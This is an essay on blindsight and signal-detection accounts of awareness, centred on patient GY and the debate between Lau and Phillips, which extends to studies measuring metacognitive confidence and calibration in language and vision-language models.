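The most studied blindsight patient, known as GY, lost almost all of the primary visual cortex in his left hemisphere after a traffic accident at the age of eight. He reports having no vision to his right. In *Awareness-related activity in prefrontal and parietal cortices in blindsight*, Persaud, Lau and colleagues (2011) compared his brain activity for stimuli in each visual field, after matching his performance between the two. Prefrontal and parietal areas were more active when the stimulus was in the sighted field, where he was aware of it. The difference in awareness between his two fields is far greater than masking produces in healthy observers. But the two conditions again differ in more than awareness, because signals from the blind field reach the rest of the brain by different routes.

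Ko and Lau (2012), in *A detection theoretic explanation of blindsight*, proposed that blindsight patients deny seeing because the brain does not update its criterion after damage to the primary visual cortex suddenly weakens its visual signals. The brain set that criterion by learning, over a lifetime, how strong the signals usually were.

As an invented example, suppose that before the injury the evidence averages 0 on blank trials and 3 on target trials, with a standard deviation of 1. With a criterion of 1.5, the person says "seen" on 93% of target trials and 7% of blank trials. After the injury, the target average falls to 0.6 and the standard deviation to 0.6, which leaves a d' of 1. With a well-placed criterion, now 0.3, the person would report 69% of targets. If the criterion stays at 1.5, he reports only 7%. But when he has to say which of two intervals contained the target, he can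 choose the one with more evidence, and he is right 76% of the time.

The old criterion is two of the new standard deviations from the neutral point. Paul Azzopardi and Alan Cowey found that GY's criterion was about this far from neutral when they asked him whether a stimulus was present. He had almost no bias in forced choice.

An outdated criterion alone does not explain why GY's sensitivity to stationary stimuli was lower when he answered "yes" or "no" than his forced-choice performance implied. Ko and Lau's model accounts for this by also letting the criterion fluctuate from trial to trial. If the fluctuation is as large as the noise in the evidence, the measured d' in the yes/no task falls from 1 to 0.71, while forced-choice performance is unaffected. Unstable confidence criteria would likewise make his confidence a poor predictor of his accuracy.

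The model and the TMS result share an explanation, although one predicts too little reported visibility and the other too much. In both cases, the brain interprets altered signals as if nothing had changed, so it mistakes weaker signals for the absence of a stimulus and noisier signals for its presence. *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases* describes a related simulation in an artificial neural network. Reducing activity in the first layer to 1% of normal left d' high but brought meta-d' close to zero.

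It is harder to explain why GY's criterion would still be wrong decades after his accident. Peters and colleagues suggest that the damage itself may prevent the criterion from updating, perhaps because the connections between visual and prefrontal areas can no longer recalibrate. They give no direct evidence for this.

### Is blindsight degraded conscious vision?

The philosopher Ian Phillips accepts much of this description but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Blindsight Is Qualitatively Degraded Conscious Vision* (2021), he argues that patients do see consciously in the blind field, but that the experience is so poor and so unlike normal vision that they are reluctant to call it seeing. This view predicts an extremely conservative criterion. Phillips also uses the unstable criterion to explain GY's results with stationary stimuli, and he redraws Ko and Lau's diagram of how it lowers measured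 sensitivity.

Phillips responds to experiments that match performance by arguing that people can be equally accurate without seeing in the same way. A colour-blind driver can tell from the position of the lit lamp that a traffic light means stop, while someone who cannot recognise shapes can tell from its colour. Both do equally well, but their experiences differ. GY might likewise have a strange, faint experience in one visual field and an ordinary one in the other, and apply a stricter criterion to the strange one. He makes the same point about the 2006 masking experiment, citing Jannati and Di Lollo.

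A harder case for Phillips is a test in which GY had to name the quadrant where a striped patch did *not* appear. When a high-contrast patch appeared in his blind field, GY wrongly chose its location 62% of the time, almost as often as when he was asked to find it (64%). Persaud and Cowey, who ran the test, argued that he would have avoided that location if he had been conscious of the patch. Phillips replies that GY may have followed a simple rule of answering as usual unless he definitely saw the patch. If his criterion for seeing it was very strict, he would almost never have made the exception. This explanation is coherent, but nobody has shown that GY used this strategy.

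Matthias Michel and Lau replied in 2021 in *Is blindsight possible under signal detection theory?* They grant that some patients retain some awareness of some stimuli, but argue that awareness can still be much worse than visual sensitivity would suggest, and that blindsight is important because of this relative loss. They also deny that changes in criterion always affect reporting alone, since some may be perceptual.

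The two sides therefore disagree less about GY's behaviour than about what his criterion is. Phillips thinks it determines whether GY acknowledges an experience he already has, while Lau thinks it may help determine whether he has the experience at all. *Deflating inflation* objects to Lau's view, pointing out that Ko and Lau set out to explain patterns of detection and confidence because conscious experience is hard to define, and then assumed without argument that those patterns reveal experience.

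A betting task in the blind field could test the extreme positions. If GY has no awareness at all, he should choose at random between a target and a blank. Phillips and the simplest form of Ko and Lau's model both predict that he would favour the target. If he did, that would count against complete unawareness but would not decide between Phillips and Lau, and he might still be acting on a hunch. In 2017, Peters and colleagues noted that nobody knew how blindsight patients would perform on such a task.

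One patient would be enough to show that discrimination without awareness is possible, if the measure of awareness is sound. More trials with GY cannot show that the measure is sound, because the same doubt applies to every trial. His case is also weak evidence of how common blindsight is. Scans suggest that his brain has reorganised considerably since childhood, and the review *The nature of blindsight* distinguishes several types of the condition, which affect awareness differently.

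### From confidence to reality monitoring

Imagination, like hunches, makes it difficult to infer experience from confidence, since a person can vividly imagine a face without taking it to be in front of her. In Lau's more recent theory, perceptual reality monitoring, the higher stage of processing instead classifies an early sensory signal as a reflection of the world, a product of the person's own imagination or noise. In this theory, conscious perception occurs when this stage classifies the signal as a reliable reflection of the world now. In blindsight, as Closer to Truth's *Lau's Perceptual Reality Monitoring Theory* quotes Lau, the early representation occurs "without the corresponding higher-order representation". The patient can use the signal to guess but has no experience of seeing.

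Nadine Dijkstra and colleagues studied this kind of judgment in *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality* (2025), on which Nakamura and Lau wrote a commentary. Participants looked for faint striped patterns in visual noise while imagining a pattern with the same or a different tilt. When the tilts matched, they more often reported that a real pattern was there. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, increased with both real and imagined input and predicted these judgments, including mistaken ones. Activity in frontal regions reflected the yes-or-no judgment. The findings suggest that the brain adds the two signals and treats the sum as real when it exceeds a threshold.

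That fits Lau's theory better than a confidence rating does, because participants judged whether something was there rather than whether their answer was right. But a threshold for "real" is still a criterion, and the scans alone cannot show whether shifting it would change the experience or only the report.

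## The same measures applied to AI systems

In 2017, before researchers used signal-detection measures on language models, Dehaene, Lau and Kouider divided "consciousness" into two functions in *What is consciousness, and could machines have it?* The first, global availability, means selecting a piece of information so that the whole system can recall it, act on it and report it. The second, self-monitoring, means being able to obtain information about one's own processing, such as whether one knows something or has just made an error.

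Dehaene and colleagues argue that each function can occur without the other and that much of human intelligence needs neither. In one experiment they cite, moving dots that people could not see helped them judge the direction of later dots, but did not affect their confidence in those judgments. They concluded that deep-learning networks mostly performed computations that the brain carries out unconsciously. This conclusion applied to the networks of 2017, not necessarily to later systems. But their account of self-monitoring suggests testing whether any given system's confidence separates its correct answers from its errors.

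### Human-like biases from training data

In *Natural statistics support a rational account of confidence biases*, Taylor Webb, Lau and colleagues trained deep neural networks to classify naturalistic images and to estimate the chance that each classification was right. The networks' confidence diverged from their accuracy in several of the ways that human confidence does. One is the positive evidence bias, in which confidence depends mostly on evidence for the chosen answer and too little on evidence against it. Strengthening both kinds of evidence together can therefore increase confidence without improving accuracy.

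Lau told RIKEN (2023) that the networks learn the noise structure of natural images, which differs from the noise that standard models assume. In an invented example of how this could produce the bias, an observer gathers separate evidence for a square and for a diamond, each with a standard deviation of 1. A shape adds its strength only to the evidence for that shape. If every shape has the same strength, only the difference between the two amounts of evidence matters.

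Now suppose the strength is 1 on half the trials and 3 on the rest. If the evidence is 1 for the square and 0 for the diamond, the probability of a square is 75%. If it is 3 for the square and 2 for the diamond, the probability is 92%, although the difference is still 1. Larger amounts of evidence suggest a strong stimulus, which makes the same difference more informative. An observer who has learned this will seem biased to an experimenter who assumes a fixed strength.

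The bias has other possible explanations. Kozyra, O'Neill and Fleming (2026), in *Confidence Is Detection-Like in High-Dimensional Spaces*, show that it also appears when an ideal observer considers more possibilities than the experimenter intended. With ten equally likely options, the evidence against the chosen one is spread over nine rivals, so extra support for any single rival has little effect on confidence. *Human-like dissociations between confidence and accuracy in convolutional neural networks* questions whether the bias is needed to explain human confidence, because models based on it usually fit worse than alternatives such as models with noisy metacognition. On any of these accounts, a network can show human-like confidence without having human-like experience.

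### M-ratios for language models

Researchers disagree about whether language models can judge their own answers. In their survey *Metacognition in LLMs*, Liu, Gani and colleagues (2026) find no agreed definition of metacognition for these models. Some of the studies they review report behaviour that resembles metacognition, while others conclude that the models are far from giving effective confidence judgments.

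Servajean and Servajean (2026), in *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, followed the human procedure closely. On each trial, they opened a new conversation and gave the model one sentence. The model chose between two answers and rated its confidence from 1 to 5. The first task was to judge whether the sentence was positive or negative, the second whether it came from speech or writing, and the third whether someone had deleted a "the" from it. Each model completed 20,000 trials of the first task and 10,000 of each of the others, far more than a human observer could, so the estimates are fairly precise. For example, GPT-5's M-ratio (meta-d' divided by d') on the first task has a 95% interval of 0.82 to 0.89.

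| Task | GPT-5: M-ratio (type 2 AUROC) | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp: M-ratio (type 2 AUROC) | Mistral-Medium-2508: M-ratio (type 2 AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or negative | 0.86 (0.87) | 0.69 (0.80) | 0.90 (0.85) |
| Speech or writing | 0.87 (0.73) | 0.65 (0.63) | 0.77 (0.67) |
| Missing "the" | 0.83 (0.77) | 0.71 (0.57) | 0.69 (0.55) |

Every M-ratio was reliably below 1, so the confidence ratings were informative but did not reflect all the evidence behind the decisions. Type 2 AUROC and M-ratio can also support different conclusions about metacognition. DeepSeek's type 2 AUROC fell from 0.80 on the first task to 0.57 on the third, while its M-ratio barely changed. Its d' also fell, from 3.24 to 1.26, so the lower AUROC does not by itself show a collapse in metacognition. The models also used less of the confidence scale outside the first task, which probably lowered the AUROC further.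 An ideal rater with DeepSeek's meta-d' on the third task would have an AUROC close to 0.65 on a fine-grained scale.

In a second experiment, Servajean and Servajean told the models that one of the two answers carried a high risk if wrong. On the first task, GPT-5's criterion was 0.25 without a warning, −0.63 when one answer was risky and 0.93 when the other was, with no clear change in d'. Each warning made GPT-5 less likely to give the risky answer. DeepSeek and Mistral usually shifted in the same direction but by less, and in some conditions they did not shift reliably.

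These results depend on assumptions that fit vision experiments better than this one. Meta-d' normally assumes that the evidence for the two kinds of stimulus forms bell (Gaussian) curves of equal width. In a vision experiment, the same stimulus appears many times, so the curves mainly describe noise inside the observer. Here, every trial used a different sentence, so the curves mainly describe differences between sentences, which may not necessarily be Gaussian or equally wide. Servajean and Servajean, who thank Lau and his colleague Kiyofumi Miyoshi for feedback on this point, note that equal widths are more plausible when an observer compares two stimuli on each trial.

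### Open questions and the option to abstain

Meta-d' also assumes a choice between two answers, whereas people often ask language models open-ended questions. In *Do LLMs Know What They Know?*, Cacioli (2026) put 8,000 factual questions to four open models with seven to nine billion parameters, at seven randomness settings. Cacioli measured a model's confidence as the average log-probability it assigned to the tokens, or pieces of words, in its answer, rather than having the model rate its own confidence. This average partly reflects how predictable the wording is, so it is not a pure measure of confidence in the fact.

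An open-ended question involves no separate two-choice decision from which to calculate d'. An earlier version of the paper treated correct and incorrect answers as if they were the two stimuli, so d' and meta-d' came from the same table of correctness and confidence. This forced the ratio of meta-d' to d' close to 1 regardless of the model's metacognition, and Cacioli withdrew the results.

The replacement measure is the fraction of the uncertainty about whether an answer is correct that the confidence signal removes. A score of 0 means that confidence is uninformative, and 1 means that it identifies every error. The two imaginary observers were both right on 80 of 100 trials, but the one with metacognitive sensitivity would score 0.17 and the other 0. The measure does not assume a two-choice task or bell-curve distributions. However, it does not compare confidence with the evidence available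 for the decision, so it cannot fully replace the M-ratio.

On one set of trivia questions, metacognitive scores ranged from 0.151 for Gemma-2 to 0.300 for the base version of Llama 3. Cacioli simulated abstention by keeping only the most confident half of each model's answers. Accuracy rose from 47.8% to 74.0% for the base Llama, from 58.4% to 82.8% for the Llama version trained to follow instructions, and from 62.7% to 80.1% for Gemma. Models with higher metacognitive scores gained more accuracy.

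With only four models, a perfect match in order would occur by chance about 4% of the time. The less accurate models also had more room to improve. A perfect confidence signal would have raised the base Llama's accuracy by 47.8 points and Gemma's by 37.3. The base Llama achieved 55% of its possible gain, the instruction-trained version 59% and Gemma 47%, so ranking the models by this share reverses the order of the two Llamas. The score and the gain also come from the same answers and confidence values, so some agreement is inevitable. Confidence was still useful in practice, since all three models became much more accurate when they answered only the questions on which it was high.

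The scores also depend on how the answers are marked. Cacioli's first scoring program missed 53% of one model's correct answers, largely because it did not recognise correct answers inside longer sentences. After a correction, Mistral fell from first to third of the four models, and an apparent rule that more accurate models have less informative confidence no longer held. The corrected program still rejects some correct answers.

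### How the rating scale changes the result

Researchers can ask a model to state its confidence without needing access to token probabilities, but the answer depends on the rating scale. Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, asked six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to rate their confidence in their answers to questions about general knowledge, mathematics and common misconceptions. On a scale from 0 to 100, each model's three most common ratings made up 78% to 92% of its total. Gemini rated its confidence at 100 on 68% of questions, but only 79% of those answers were right.

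Dai and Wang report M-ratios from 0.62 to 0.92 on this scale. All six models had higher M-ratios on a scale from 0 to 20, with GPT-5.2 rising from 0.92 to 0.95 and one of the Llama 4 models from 0.82 to 0.89. On a scale from 60 to 100, the models' ratings bunched near the top and every model's M-ratio fell, to 0.69 for GPT-5.2.

These figures are not comparable with human M-ratios. Dai and Wang calculate d' from the confidence ratings, so Cacioli's objection seems to apply. The formula they give for meta-d' is also that of the simple "type 2 d'", which changes with the confidence criterion. One of their cut-offs for high confidence is 90% of the way up the scale. Only a rating of 5 exceeds it on a scale from 0 to 5, but both 19 and 20 exceed it on a scale from 0 to 20. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from moving the cut-off. The clustering on round numbers does not depend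 on these calculations, and it shows that a stated number reflects habits of reporting as well as uncertainty.

### Confidence without visibility

In *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?*, Fauzan and Surya (2026) tested five small vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They added simulated fog or murky water to photographs and asked which of four objects was inside a red box. In fog, accuracy stayed high until visibility fell to about 60 metres, then dropped to chance (25%) as visibility approached 4 metres. One model, Qwen3-VL-2B, was right on 99% of clear images, 38% at 7.8 metres and 25% at 3.9 metres.

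At the lowest visibility, 1.95 metres, four of the models were still confident. The average probability they assigned to their chosen option was between 0.68 and 0.84, and their average stated confidence was between 61% and 100%. The fifth model's token probabilities fell with accuracy, but it was underconfident even on clearer images. Asking for a low number if the image was unclear did not solve the problem. With that instruction, Qwen3-VL-2B's average stated confidence in the thickest fog was 96%.

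Fauzan and Surya did not calculate meta-d', which would have been of little use in the thickest fog. When accuracy is at chance, even an ideal observer cannot tell her correct answers from her errors, but she should know that she is guessing. The models' failure is therefore one of calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy. It is the reverse of blindsight, in which patients can perform above chance while believing that they are guessing.

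The same models often declined to answer when the options included "I cannot tell, the image is too unclear to decide". At 7.8 metres in fog, the four confident models chose it on 85% to 97% of trials. When the option was "I don't know" instead, Qwen3-VL-2B abstained on only 53%. The models therefore had some information about visibility that their confidence did not reflect, but whether they used it depended on the question. When Fauzan and Surya asked whether the box contained a particular object, these four models rarely abstained and mostly answered "no" in thick fog.

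### An artificial version of blindsight

Phua (2025), in *Can We Test Consciousness Theories on AI?*, tried to produce blindsight in a small artificial agent by removing the part that monitored its decisions. The agent moved around a simple grid, saw a noisy cue and reported which of two kinds it was. A memory called the workspace held information about the cue. A second component, the self-model, received a summary of the workspace, the agent's recurrent memory and its intended actions. Phua trained the self-model to help predict whether the agent's decision would be right.

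Phua then replaced the self-model's output with zeros, without retraining the agent. Across 20 separately trained agents, average accuracy was 88.5% with the self-model and 88.2% without it. The type 2 AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.50, which is chance level. Phua presents this as support for higher-order theories' prediction that metacognition needs a separate representation of the system's own state.

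Most of the result follows from how Phua wired the system. The component that produced the confidence rating received input only from the self-model. With that input fixed at zero, it gave almost the same rating on every trial, about 0.54, and a constant rating cannot separate correct answers from errors. The component that chose the actions read the workspace directly, so removing the self-model could not impair it. The experiment confirms the separation between the two pathways that Phua had built in.

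The intact agent's score of 0.92 shows that the self-model learned something useful. Phua could test whether a self-model is necessary by training a confidence component that reads the workspace directly. If that component did equally well, metacognition in this task would not need a separate self-model. Results from one agent hint at this, since its self-model failed to produce informative confidence and a simple classifier reading the workspace did better.

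The comparison with patients is also weak. In Phua's task, any confidence above 0.5 counts as a bet that the answer is right, so an agent whose confidence stays at about 0.54 would bet on nearly every trial. A blindsight patient would deny seeing the stimulus, and the injury affects early visual processing, not a later monitoring stage. Webb and colleagues' simulation matches the injury more closely, because they weakened the first layer of the network, on which both the decision and the confidence estimate depended. Phua states that the agents are not conscious.

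### What confidence can establish about experience

A confidence signal that separates correct answers from errors can help a person decide which answers to check, whatever produces it and even if it is not evidence of experience. The signal also need not involve self-monitoring in Dehaene and colleagues' sense, because a second model could predict many of the first model's errors by reading the same questions and estimating how hard they are, without any information about the first model's internal processing. Servajean and Servajean accordingly make no claim about whether the models they tested monitor themselves or only imitate human behaviour.

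Taschereau-Dumouchel, Hwang, Lau and LeDoux published *The Ethical Impasse of Current Consciousness Science* in Neuron in May 2026. According to AlphaGalileo's *Can AI Really Be Conscious?*, the paper argues that many common experiments on consciousness still do not separate awareness from performance, so a brain response found only for seen stimuli may be a marker of successful processing. If researchers find the same marker in an AI system, an animal or laboratory-grown brain tissue, it may show only that the system processes information well.

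The paper argues that present methods cannot reliably determine whether AI systems are conscious, and that strong claims could damage the field, as poorly supported claims about consciousness did before the rise of behaviourism in the early twentieth century. Lau says that scientific claims need especially rigorous foundations if they are to influence AI ethics or animal welfare. He and his co-authors recommend paying more attention to conditions such as blindsight.

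That remedy is harder to apply to a machine. The equivalent test would compare two conditions in which a model is equally accurate but differs in how often it reports seeing something. A change of prompt alone might produce this difference, since a warning about risk moved GPT-5's criterion without clearly changing its d'. Researchers also have no reference case for an AI system, whereas they can compare a blindsight patient's blind field with his sighted field, where they already accept that he has visual experience.
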